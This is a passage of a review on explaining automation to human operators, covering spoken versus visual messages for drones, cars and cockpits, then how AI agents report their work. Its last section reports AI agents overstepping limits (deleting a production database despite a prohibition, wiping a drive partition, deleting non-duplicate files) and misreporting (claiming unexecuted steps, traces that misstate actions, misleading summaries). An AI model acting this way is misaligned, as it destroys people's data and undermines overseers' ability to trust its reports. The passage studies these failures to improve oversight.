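
These figures compare how much each group changed between its first and second drive. The visual line with spoken reasons gave the best combination of results. The drivers who heard everything often said the amount of information was overwhelming, even though the spoken positions and reasons never overlapped. Those who saw the line did not complain of this.

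Kaufman and colleagues argue that a spoken position makes the driver do extra work. "The left edge" does not specify an exact spot, so the driver has to turn the words into a place on the road. With a line on the track, the driver can skip that step. On this view, the driver's ears being free is not enough reason to use speech if the driver then has to picture what the voice describes.

The experiment is only modest evidence against using speech to convey positions, because the group that heard only positions got as close to the racing line as the group that saw it. Speech seems to have become a problem when it also had to convey the reasons. The researchers also compared each group with the one that had no instructions, and did not test the all-spoken version directly against the version with the line. Mental workload was highest in the all-spoken group and lowest in the group with the line,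 as expected, but the differences were not significant.

The participants' opinions did not show which coach taught best. Their trust in the coach, confidence and self-rated expertise rose over the session, with no significant differences between the groups. Ninety percent of all participants found the coach helpful, although about a quarter of the sample had received no explanation from it. The group with the visual line and spoken reasons scored highest on a five-question quiz about the racing line, but not significantly higher than the others.

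The result suggests how to divide a message between speech and visuals, although the drivers were learning a racetrack rather than supervising a machine, and none of them had to correct a false belief about what the coach was doing. The power-line drone could show its detour on the map and say, "Avoiding closed airspace until 14:20". Describing the detour aloud, as in "turning north-east for 400 metres, then following the river", would make the operator picture a route that the map already shows.

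### The results side by side

The five experiments differ in what they compared and in what they could have detected:

| Study | Task and sample | Comparison | Understanding | Performance | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bogg and colleagues | Clearing radar targets, 24 people | Voice, short-lived text or no messages | No overall difference, but scores were too low to tell | About 4% more targets with voice than with no messages; no significant overall advantage over text | No trust scale; higher teamwork ratings with voice |
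| Avetisyan and colleagues | Watching a self-driving car, 340 people | Text with or without voice | Slightly better with voice | Not measured | No significant difference |
| Avgousti | Riding in a self-driving car in virtual reality, 36 people | Voice or text | Not measured | No significant difference in interventions | No significant difference |
| Robbemond and colleagues | Judging online claims, 375 people | Speech, text, graphs or combinations | Not separated from agreement | 56% correct with speech, 47% with text; the AI was always right | No significant difference |
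| Kaufman and colleagues | Learning to drive a racetrack, 41 people | Spoken or visual positions, with or without spoken reasons | No significant difference on a quiz | Visual line with spoken reasons beat no instructions; the all-spoken version did not | No significant difference |

Only Avetisyan and colleagues found that a voice improved scores on a test of understanding, and they used it together with text. Using both is also the safer choice for the drone on practical grounds. If the voice gives the reason for a turn and the same words stay on the map until the drone rejoins the line, an operator who was looking elsewhere can hear the reason, and one who was talking on the radio can read it afterwards.

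## What should a spoken explanation say, how long should it be, and when should it come?

If the power-line drone speaks, a longer message can give the reason for its detour, but the operator may stop listening before hearing it. Bogg compared short spoken messages with longer ones that gave reasons, and included a few minutes in which some of the advice was wrong.

### Silence, short messages and reasons

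In this experiment, the last of his three, 36 volunteers policed simulated drone traffic over the English Midlands. Twelve had aviation industry experience, five of them as pilots. All the volunteers ran the simulator on their own computers at home during Covid restrictions. A map showed five to seven drones at a time, and the volunteers had to keep unauthorised ones away from towns and from sites such as prisons and airfields. About 30 seconds before a drone broke the rules, a software agent recommended contacting its pilot, sending a security drone to intercept it, or marking a warning zone around it. The volunteers could follow this advice, do something else, or act before the agent gave any.

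Everyone completed three ten-minute trials. In one, the agent gave its warnings and advice only on the screen. In another, it also spoke them in short, factual messages. In the remaining one, the spoken messages included a reason, for example that there was still time to contact the pilot. All the advice was right until the last few minutes of the final trial.

| Measure, while the advice was right | Silent | Short speech | Speech with reasons |
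|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Recommendations followed | 75% | 85% | 85% |
| Orders given, as a share of those needed to follow all the advice | 141% | 133% | 126% |
| Average score per drone | 22.4 | 22.9 | 22.8 |
| Correct answers per SAGAT freeze | 5.2 | 5.7 | 5.5 |

Neither the scores nor the SAGAT answers differed significantly. Someone who only followed the agent would have averaged 22.5 points, so participants' own judgement added almost nothing to their scores.

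Speech did change how participants worked. With either spoken version, they followed more of the advice, changed their minds less often and repeated fewer orders. Adding reasons made them less likely to break off an attempt to contact a drone's pilot, and they opened fewer pages of details about individual drones. These effects were small. Bogg also analysed hundreds of drones and recommendations as if each came from a different person, which makes the effects look more certain than they are.

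He took the drop in page views as a sign that participants needed less effort to stay aware of the situation. But he used no workload scale in this experiment, and people who had stopped checking would also open fewer pages. The steady SAGAT scores slightly support his interpretation. Checking less had no bad consequences for participants at this stage, because the agent was always right.

Participants trusted the agent more when it spoke, but adding reasons to its messages did not raise trust significantly further. All but one preferred the agent to have a voice. Seventeen liked the short messages best, 13 preferred the ones with reasons, and five were undecided.

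The effect of the reasons is hard to interpret because participants often cut the warnings off. Warnings with a reason lasted 10 to 12 seconds, and participants cut off 87 percent of them, hearing about five seconds on average. Short warnings lasted six or seven seconds, and participants cut off 65 percent of them. The recommendation came in the last two or three seconds, so many participants must have read it on the screen. Some probably never heard the full reason. Bogg suggests that they read the reason in the message window, or that knowing one was available affected them. A trial with written reasons and no voice would have helped to separate these possibilities.

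### When the advice went wrong

Near the end of the last trial, the agent announced a fault in its speed calculations and told participants to review each recommendation carefully. The version that gave reasons also said the agent might misjudge how soon a drone would enter restricted airspace. The agent gave wrong advice in two of the four incidents that followed. Each participant experienced the fault with only one version of the agent, and the published percentages imply that 10 had the silent version, 15 had the version with short speech and 11 had the version that gave reasons.

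With the silent agent, participants followed about as much advice as before. With short speech, they still followed 72 or 78 percent (the thesis gives both figures). Those who heard reasons followed only 51 percent. Because half the advice was wrong, Bogg took this as evidence that their trust was calibrated.

But following about half of the recommendations doesn't show that participants could tell good advice from bad. Suppose three operators each follow two of four recommendations, of which two are right and two are wrong. One follows the two right ones, another the two wrong ones, and the third one of each. All three follow 50 percent, but only the first can tell which advice is good. Errors and penalties rose with every version of the agent, and Bogg himself concluded that participants who got reasons were no better at recognising the right action. The reasons seem to have made them more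 sceptical of all the advice.

He also pointed out that participants rejected about one in seven recommendations before the fault. All of that advice was right, so rejecting it does not show good judgement.

Participants' comments are just as ambiguous. With the silent agent, seven of the ten said the fault had lowered their trust, and none said their trust was unaffected. When the agent gave reasons, four of the 11 reported lower trust and five reported no change. Bogg considered this steadier trust a benefit, but trust that stays the same when half the advice becomes wrong is not calibrated either. Seven people, a few from each group, mentioned that the fault had increased their workload.

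After the fault, the group given reasons looked up drones' flight plans more often, while the group given short spoken messages did so less often, so the longer messages may have prompted people to check. However, the announcement did not tell them how to recognise a wrong recommendation. An announcement such as "Speed readings unreliable. Judge arrival times from the map" would have given them something specific to do.

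Bogg also found signs of over-reliance. In each trial, the agent made no recommendation about 14 of the drones. Participants could earn points by contacting some of these, but they acted on only 21 percent, and about half of those actions could not earn anything. With the other drones, they mostly waited for the agent to point out a problem. They did this whether or not the agent spoke aloud, so the voice was not the cause.

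He reconciled this with calibrated trust by distinguishing trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. But his main evidence for calibrated trust was how much of the advice participants followed, which is also behaviour. He also suggested that waiting for the agent might be a form of teamwork, with the agent acting as lookout. That is reasonable if the agent never misses an incident. The experiment could not show what happens when participants wait for a warning that never comes, because the planned fault affected the agent's recommendations and the agent still drew attention to each incident.

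### When the operator speaks too

An operator can also say information aloud. In the Japanese safety practice of *shisa kanko*, workers point at things and call out what they observe, which slows them down and makes them attend to each step. Bogg's second experiment used this idea in the radar task in which people clear coloured squares before they reach the centre of the screen.

Twenty-six people did the task twice, once giving orders by keyboard to a silent agent and once speaking them. In the spoken version, each order included the target's number and colour, as in "add one red", and the agent replied with the target's number, colour and size. Because the operator's speech and the agent's speech were introduced together, the results cannot show how much the operator's own speech contributed.

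Participants remembered more when they and the agent spoke, but only about what one of them had said:

| SAGAT recall question | Quiet | Speaking |
|---|---:|---:|
| All questions | 13% | 17% |
| Colour, spoken by both | 32% | 42% |
| Size, spoken only by the agent | 18% | 24% |

They did not remember distance, speed, reward or penalty significantly better. Their recall of targets they had not yet ordered the agent to clear was slightly lower, at 11 percent compared with 14 percent. Bogg warns that speaking about some objects may draw attention away from others.

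Participants also worked more slowly, cleared fewer targets and earned fewer points when speaking. Bogg argues that their decisions became safer because they prioritised larger targets and those closest to the centre. This may be right, but slower work could produce the same pattern by giving targets more time to approach. Participants also let targets get closer to the centre before clearing them, which is not safer. None of the nine performance measures counted collisions or targets that got through, so the results do not show whether the decisions were safer.

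Speech takes time even when it helps. Bogg had to slow the simulation by 20 percent because the agent needed just over two seconds to say "Processing one red large" and would otherwise have interrupted itself. A drone operator can't slow a real flight to make time for speech, because the weather keeps changing and the battery keeps draining.

Even so, having an operator say one important fact aloud may help. An operator who repeats "closed until 14:20" may remember the time better. If the operator is asked why the drone turned and wrongly answers "avoiding rain", a colleague or the system can correct the mistake at once.

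### Four kinds of message

Bogg based the agent's messages on British rules for radio communication between aircraft and controllers. For the power-line drone, the four main kinds could look like this:

| Kind | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Points out a risk | "Battery low for last pylon" |
| Advice | Recommends an action the operator can reject | "Recommend skipping pylon 34" |
| Information | Describes the situation | "Airspace closed until 14:20" |
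| Acknowledgement | Confirms an order or a completed action | "Skipping pylon 34" |

When two messages compete, the system needs a rule for which to speak first. Bogg ranked acknowledgements first, then warnings, advice and information. He reasoned that the operator's order might already address the danger, so the operator should hear that the agent had received it. But acknowledgements in the drone experiment lasted six or seven seconds, which is a long time to delay a new warning. A designer could put warnings first, as the FAA's cockpit guidance does, and acknowledge orders with a tone or a word on the screen.

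Messages also need a predictable structure. Bogg adapted one that medical teams use to hand over information. It starts with a word that gets attention, then describes the situation, assesses it and recommends an action. The assessment includes the reason, which operators may badly need. In 2009, the autopilot of Air France flight 447 disconnected after ice blocked a speed sensor. French investigators, whom Bogg quotes, reported that the crew did not know why it had disconnected. The pilots took ten seconds to identify the likely fault, and even then could not connect what they saw with the messages on their display. The message "Autopilot off, airspeed unreliable" would have stated both the event and its cause.

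Some researchers favour natural language because it makes an agent seem more like a colleague, and pilots in NASA's trials asked for it. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority warns that everyday speech contains slang, unclear pronunciation and non-standard phrases that cause misunderstandings. It recommends short, simple messages in plain language at a steady pace. Bogg followed that advice, so his results provide little evidence about free conversation. Standard phrases let an operator recognise a message from its first words, but only if the operator understands the terms, and even a standard term such as HOLD can be misunderstood. For the drone, fixed wording would suit alerts and ordinary sentences would suit answers to questions.

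The designer must also decide whether to tell the operator what to do or only describe the situation. A directive message such as "Pull up" saves time when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. A nondirective message such as "Airspace closed until 14:20" leaves the decision to the operator, and it is easier to challenge than "Accept detour" because it contains a fact the operator can check. In Bogg's first experiment, participants followed risky suggestions more often when they heard them than when they read them, which is a reason to be careful with spoken directives. None of his experiments compared directive and nondirective messages based on the same facts.

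### One warning in three versions

Suppose the drone turns away from the line and its operator thinks it is avoiding rain. The lengths below assume speech at 150 words a minute, counting "14:20" as two words.

| Version | Text | Length |
|---|---|---:|
| Directive | "Accept the detour" | 1 second |
| Full sentence | "Route changed. I have received a notice that the airspace ahead is closed for a rescue helicopter until 14:20, so I am flying around it and will return to pylon 31" | 13 seconds |
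| Reason first | "Airspace closed until 14:20. Drone flying around it. Notice issued 14:08" | 6 seconds |

The directive is the quickest, but it doesn't correct the belief about rain.

The full sentence corrects the false belief if the operator hears enough of it. Bogg's participants stopped listening to the longer warnings after about five seconds on average. By then, the voice has only reached "the airspace ahead is", just before the word that contradicts the belief.

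In the last version, the operator hears the reason and the return time in the first two seconds. Someone who stops listening after five seconds misses only part of the notice's time of issue, which can stay displayed on the map. An operator who doubts the closure can also check the message against the list of current notices. The message leaves out the helicopter and the pylon number, which the operator can look up or ask about.

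Researchers could test the three versions by letting operators cut off the voice and then asking them what the drone will do when the rain stops. They would also need a flight with an outdated notice, to see how each version affects operators when the drone is wrong.

### A log, a "Why?" button and a display that agrees

Bogg recommends making spoken reasons optional and keeping a written record of every message, including interrupted ones. An operator who cut off the voice can then find the reason in the record. A "Why?" button lets the first message stay short, as long as that message includes the fact that contradicts the operator's belief about rain.

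The voice and the display also have to agree. They can differ even when the drone has no fault, because speech takes time and messages may wait in a queue. If an airspace closure ends early while a message about it is waiting, the map may already show open airspace when the voice says "closed until 14:20", and the operator has to work out which is newer. To avoid this, the software can produce the speech and the map from the same record, check that record again just before speaking, and drop any message that is out of date. If the operator has already heard the old message, the voice should say "Correction. Airspace now open".

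Agreement between the voice and the map doesn't prove that either is right. When the drone relies on an outdated notice, both repeat the same mistake, and an operator might take the second as confirmation of the first. Showing the notice's source and time makes it clear that both depend on that one notice.

### Now, later or not at all

Even a well-worded message can come at a bad moment. In *When2Talk*, Hamid, Li and Liang (2026) studied whether a talking car should mention every event as soon as it happens. Forty-one people aged 19 to 30 rode as passengers in a virtual-reality simulation of a self-driving car. They watched the road, did a counting task with regular breaks on a phone, or watched videos on the phone. One version of the car's agent mentioned every event immediately. A selective version spoke immediately, waited 20 seconds or stayed silent, following a plan the researchers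 fixed in advance.

Passengers rated each event on a scale from 1 to 7. In each pair below, the first number is for the agent that always spoke and the second for the selective agent.

| Event and passenger's activity | Selective agent | Interruption | Usefulness |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Pedestrian crossing, watching the road | Silent | 3.7 / 1.5 | 4.7 / 2.4 |
| Roadworks, watching the road | Silent | 3.9 / 1.6 | 3.9 / 2.5 |
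| Emergency vehicle, counting task | Spoke at once | 1.9 / 2.5 | 5.9 / 5.9 |
| Later arrival time, counting task | Waited | 4.0 / 2.6 | 4.0 / 4.2 |
| Blocked drop-off point, watching videos | Waited | 4.3 / 2.5 | 5.1 / 4.8 |
| Slight slowdown, watching videos | Silent | 4.4 / 2.2 | 3.6 / 2.4 |

Waiting reduced interruption without significantly reducing usefulness, whereas silence reduced both. Overall, passengers considered the selective agent's choices more appropriate (5.1 compared with 4.5) but did not trust the agent more. Each event had only one plan, so the study cannot show whether waiting would also have worked for the pedestrian or the roadworks.

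Some passengers did not know how to interpret silence, which one said "removes useful evidence that the system detected the event". A drone operator has the same problem, with more at stake, because silence about an airspace closure could mean that the drone classified it as unimportant or had no information about it. Hamid and colleagues suggest giving a brief acknowledgement first and the details later. The drone could say "Route changed, airspace closed" immediately and give the return time after the operator's radio call.

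These passengers had nothing to decide, and the researchers did not test their understanding. People who already trusted automated cars also rated the selective agent more favourably, so a preference for quiet may partly reflect confidence in the car. A message to an operator can wait only if the operator's false belief can do no harm in the meantime. A twenty-second delay may be fine for a new arrival time, but flight 214's airspeed fell dangerously low in about that long.

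Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveCoPilot*, went further and adapted the message to the pilot's mental state. Their system guides pilots through checks before take-off in a virtual cockpit. A sensor measures blood flow at the front of the brain, and software uses this to estimate whether the load on the pilot's memory, attention and perception is too low, too high or about right. A language model then chooses the form and detail of the guidance, following 28 rules:

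| Estimated load | Form of guidance | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | Pictures and text, sometimes with speech | More |
| About right | Pictures and speech | Instructions with some context |
| Too high | Pictures, with little or no speech | Essential instructions only |

Eight licensed pilots tried the system. They were in the target range for memory and perception more often, and finished sooner, than with the comparison versions, one of which chose its guidance at random. With so few pilots, this is early evidence that the adaptation works. The guidance was for the next step on a checklist, which a pilot can get right by following a ghostly hand that points to the correct control, so the results do not show that pilots would understand an automated system better.

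The rule for overload is risky when the operator has a false belief. A busy operator may need fewer words, but the system could leave out the reason just when the operator is most likely to act on that belief. The rule also reduces speech when the load is high, although the usual argument for speech is that it helps people whose eyes are busy. One expert Wen and colleagues interviewed thought that experienced pilots often need only audio prompts during take-off.

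Adaptation can itself confuse operators, who may not know whether the system has gone quiet because nothing is wrong or because it has classified them as overloaded. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unexpected changes in a system's behaviour can confuse users. A designer could limit this confusion by adapting only the extra detail, so that an unexpected change of route always produces the same short message.

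### European guidance on explanations and speech

In a 2024 concept paper on machine learning, which is non-binding guidance, EASA asks designers to make explanations clear and unambiguous, and to fit the level of detail to the task, the situation and the user's expertise. Designers should time explanations to suit the urgency of the situation and let users ask for more. A system that uses spoken language should acknowledge what the user wants, deal with possible misunderstandings and avoid interfering with other communication.

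These aims fit the evidence fairly well, but designers still have to work out how many seconds of speech an operator will listen to. In November 2025, EASA also published draft specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, which include human factors. Manufacturers can use this consultation draft to see what the agency may require, but they do not have to comply with it.

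## How should an AI agent report its work so that its supervisor notices mistakes?

Suppose an operator asks an AI agent to remove duplicate files from a project folder, and the agent reports "Files cleaned up". It deleted 212 files, but only 180 were exact copies. The other 32 had the same name as another file but different contents. One was a signed contract, deleted because it and an unsigned draft were both called contract.pdf. The report gives the operator no reason to look for the missing contract.

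*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 695 incidents from two public databases, including a similar reported case. A user asked the agent Claude Cowork to clean up a desktop and could not see which files it was removing. A folder with about 15 years of family photographs disappeared.

An autothrottle has a few modes, and its designer can check what the display shows in each. An agent built on a language model chooses its own steps, so its designer has no fixed set of modes to check. It also fills gaps in its instructions with assumptions, such as "same name means duplicate", and may do the same task differently the next time. The agent usually writes the report itself, so if it is wrong about what it did, the report will be wrong too.

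### What people miss in a step-by-step trace

Many agents show a trace, a running record of their plans, reasoning and actions. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 22 agent systems and proposed that regulators protect this feature. The paper also warns that the displayed reasoning may not match what determines the agent's actions, and that too much detail can overwhelm users.

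*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies that tested traces, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and shows its plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could step in at any time. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 answers were wrong. In six cases the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of the three reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, which affects the price. Two people noticed this, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened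 to be watching at the right moment.

The trace itself could be wrong. In a pizza order, it listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two.

Participants found the traces long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final answer. Some changed their minds about what they wanted during the work. When one person noticed that the agent had found only five of six tuna recipes, they decided that five were enough. A report therefore needs to show what is missing even when the operator may not mind, because the agent can't decide for them whether the result is good enough.

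### Three shorter reports

In the second study, participants judged finished tasks using three designs, with the full trace still available:

- **Flowchart:** boxes and arrows show the main steps.
- **Citation:** a short text justifies the answer, with links to screenshots.
- **Specification:** a checklist shows what the answer has to satisfy, followed by the assumptions the agent made.

A requirement for a Friday train ticket would be that the agent searched for Friday trains. An assumption behind a museum membership might be that the family will not bring guests.

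| Design | Correct judgements of wrong answers | Correct judgements of right answers | Average time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The specification did best but took longest. Each design was tested on different tasks, so the errors may have been easier to find in the specification's tasks. Each percentage for wrong answers is based on only about two dozen judgements.

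Participants' comments suggest why the flowchart did badly. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A sensible plan can still go wrong at a single step, and a flowchart of the plan doesn't show the mistake. In the clean-up, "find duplicates, delete duplicates, check folder" sounds reasonable even if one of those steps went wrong.

But the specification left some people without enough context. Participants consulted the original trace eight times when using the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations. They also ranked the full trace best for checking an answer, although they liked using it least.

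### Faster and more confident, but no better at catching errors

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking a requirement or an assumption took the participant to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the standard trace, and half the answers in each set were wrong.

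| Measure | Standard trace | New interface |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wrong answers caught, of 24 | 13 | 13 |
| Right answers accepted, of 24 | 22 | 24 |
| All judgements correct | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer, from 1 to 7 | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The counts in the first two rows follow from the study's published percentages and averages. Participants caught no more errors with the new interface than with the standard trace. Accuracy rose slightly because they accepted two right answers that participants had rejected with the standard trace.

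People who caught an error did so about 40 seconds sooner, probably because they could use the links and highlights instead of searching through the trace. But this gain is uncertain, because the 95 percent confidence interval for the effect includes zero.

The change in confidence is more worrying. With the standard trace, people were less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, but that difference disappeared with the new interface. An operator who rechecks only when in doubt would therefore lose the cue to recheck. This finding needs a larger test because it rests on 11 wrongly accepted answers per interface, some of them from the same people.

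The green ticks may have contributed. The researchers prepared them by hand and followed the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a tick. The interface made the agent's claims easier to find but no more reliable. A clear presentation could make a wrong answer more convincing, as with the chatbot that explained alerts about cyber-attacks on drones.

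Participants also tended to check what was easy to check, such as arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. One said they could check individual facts but not whether the agent's search had been complete. All of them could use a browser, and many did the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the interfaces. An operator with dozens of tasks to review would rarely have time to redo them.

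### When the report does not match the actions

To check whether an agent's report is true, researchers need a record that the agent did not write. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated cockpit that records every command and its effect. Twelve language models handled emergencies in two types of light aircraft, working the switches and systems while an imaginary captain flew. They had no emergency checklist, so they had to recall the procedure for the aircraft. The best model completed 73 percent of its runs without missing a goal or breaking a safety rule.

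The researchers then examined 557 failed runs by four of the models. In one type of failure, which they call execution drift, the model either listed a planned step and then silently dropped it, or claimed at the end to have completed a step it had never executed. The researchers count both cases together, so their results do not show how common false claims were on their own.

A report can also mislead without containing a false claim. Across all 12 models, two-thirds of the failed runs achieved the critical goals but left other required conditions unmet. "Engine restarted" could be a true summary of such a run, and a pilot who read it would have no reason to look for a switch in the wrong position.

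Reading the model's reasoning often would not have helped either. The 557 runs contained 1,580 unmet goals and broken safety rules. For 63 percent of these, the model's text gave no reason for what it did or failed to do.

Sometimes the model misread the evidence. In one run, DeepSeek's model had to put out an electrical fire but left the standby battery armed, so the fire kept burning. The fire warning stayed on, and the model guessed that it might stay lit until someone reset the system. It then opened the cabin vents and restored the power. A report based on the model's understanding would probably have described the fire as out, but a copy of the warning panel would have shown that it was still burning.

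The models were also inconsistent. Each attempted every task three times, and in 31 percent of model-task pairs, some attempts succeeded and others failed. So an operator who has seen an agent do a task correctly can't assume it took every step this time. No pilots took part, so the benchmark shows what reports need to reveal but not whether people would notice it.

### What a narrow request leaves out

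An accurate report can still omit the most important information. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) gave language models 64 invented descriptions of chest scans. Each mentioned a nodule (a small spot on the lung) and a separate life-threatening finding, such as trapped air pressing on the lung.

When Shin asked for all clinically significant findings, the four models almost always mentioned the dangerous one. When he asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, two OpenAI models mentioned the dangerous finding in 8 and 9 percent of cases, and two Anthropic models in 48 and 53 percent. When he told them to report only the nodule, none of the four mentioned the dangerous finding.

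Larger models were not reliably better. In a smaller test with 24 scenarios, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro left out the dangerous finding in nearly every valid answer to a narrow request. Claude Opus 4.8 was the exception and reported it in 83 to 96 percent of cases, even when told to mention nothing else.

Shin accepts that the models were just following instructions, and argues that this is why the omission is dangerous, since a badly chosen question produces an answer that follows instructions but omits the hazard. The same could happen with the deleted files. If the operator asks only how much disk space the agent freed, it might answer "4 gigabytes" and not mention the contract. This is an extrapolation, because these models described scans and did not take any actions.

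Shin also tried a remedy in which a second model received the original description and the first model's report, and looked for critical findings the report had left out. The second model recovered all of them in the 24 scenarios. It raised three false alerts in 24 other scenarios with nothing dangerous to find. Language models judged all the answers, and no doctor used the system.

The cry-wolf effect could undermine this remedy when omissions are rare. If 1 in 100 reports omitted something critical and the second model caught every omission, only about 7 percent of its alerts would be genuine at that false-alert rate.

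### Three reports on the same clean-up

The agent that deleted the 212 files could report its work in three ways. Suppose 12 of the 32 files without an identical copy were on a shared drive with no recycle bin, so the operator can't restore those 12.

A summary might read "Files cleaned up. 212 duplicates removed." The operator can read it in two seconds, but the word "duplicates" repeats the agent's mistake about which files were duplicates. Only an operator who already suspected a problem would look further.

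A full trace would include everything the agent did, but it would be several hundred lines long. One line might read "Matching files by name", and the operator would have to notice it and realise that files with the same name can differ. Participants in the user studies also missed errors even though the traces contained evidence of them.

The third option is a report that ordinary software builds from a record of what changed. Before each deletion, the software saves the file's location and a checksum, a short code calculated from the file's contents. It can then check whether an identical copy remains without asking the agent.

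| Line in the report | Where it comes from | Tested on people? |
|---|---|---|
| "32 of 212 deleted files have no identical copy left" | Checksums | No |
| "12 of these cannot be restored" | Record of deletions on the shared drive | No |
| "Assumed that files with the same name are duplicates" | The agent's commands, or its own account | Yes, as part of the third study's interface |
| "Archive folder not searched, access denied" | Record of failed commands | Partly, since that interface marked requirements as unknown |

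The first line works like a gap alert because the operator asked the agent to remove duplicates, and the report begins with the files that were not duplicates. As in model reconciliation, the line corrects only the operator's mistaken belief. The operator could click it to see the 32 names.

The line about assumptions is the least reliable, because an agent may not recognise that it has made an assumption. In the third study, two participants worried that a short list of assumptions meant the overview was missing something. The line about missing copies would reveal the problem even if the agent listed no assumptions, because it doesn't depend on the agent recognising them.

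A record of changes can't show a step the agent should have taken but didn't. Skipped steps were a common cause of failure in the cockpit, and the software can find them only by comparing the result with a list of requirements. An aircraft manual provides such a list, but for an open-ended request, someone has to write one. If the agent writes the list, it may leave out the same requirements it overlooks in the work.

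The record must also come from the system the agent changes. In the pizza order, the trace looked like a record but was wrong about the cart, so a report built from it would have repeated the error.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, similarly suggest that an agent finish a unit of work and then show all the changes together for review, and that auditors compare its summaries with the raw logs. Their paper argues from earlier research and does not test such reports on users.

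### Acting before the report arrives

Even a perfect report would come too late for the 12 files on the shared drive. In 60 of the incidents that Wang and colleagues studied, people could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it, and 54 of these involved agents working with little supervision. In one, a coding agent deleted a company's main database and its backups in about nine seconds. These counts come from publicly reported incidents, so they don't measure how often such failures happen.

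Wang and colleagues point out that people can undo an action only if it preserves what they need to reverse it. In another incident, Google's Antigravity agent cleared a project's temporary files with a command that deleted an entire drive partition and bypassed the recycle bin. A designer can prevent this kind of loss by allowing the agent only to move files to a holding folder, where they stay for 30 days. The operator then has time to read the report and restore the contract.

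Before an irreversible step, the system can ask for approval once and state the consequence in the question: "12 files on the shared drive have no other copy and cannot be restored. Delete them?" It should not ask 212 times, because people who approve a long series of requests stop reading them, a problem Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue.

An agent must not be able to delete files on a shared drive without asking its operator. A company founder told Replit's coding agent not to change anything, and it deleted his production database anyway. Wang and colleagues argue that an agent weighs a prohibition against its other instructions, so the prohibition is not a firm limit. The drive should therefore block the deletion until the operator approves it through a channel outside the agent.

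### Is it enough to give people a better view?

Wang and colleagues think the user could have caught the error with the family photographs if the interaction had given them the chance. The user studies suggest that a chance is often not enough. In the third study, participants had the whole trace, a browser and about five minutes per task, and they knew their job was to judge whether the answer was correct. They still missed 11 of 24 wrong answers with either interface. A missing photo folder is easier to recognise than a wrong price, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that a report should point out the discrepancy instead of just making it visible.

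Mitchell and colleagues claim more broadly that supervising agents gradually weakens the attention, judgement and skill that supervision requires. They also fear a feedback loop in which tired supervisors approve smooth reports and developers then train agents to produce more of them. The user studies can't confirm either idea because each session lasted an hour. But the studies show that people miss many errors even when they haven't worked a long shift, so rest and training alone are unlikely to solve the problem. The results also support Mitchell and colleagues' view that a better interface isn't enough by itself.

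Mitchell and colleagues suggest measuring whether supervisors stay alert by planting known errors in an agent's output and counting how many they catch. A supervisor who misses an error could be given a break, a different task or more training. For the clean-up agent, the software could occasionally propose deleting a file that it would never delete, and record whether the operator objects. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the results to judge staff instead of helping them.
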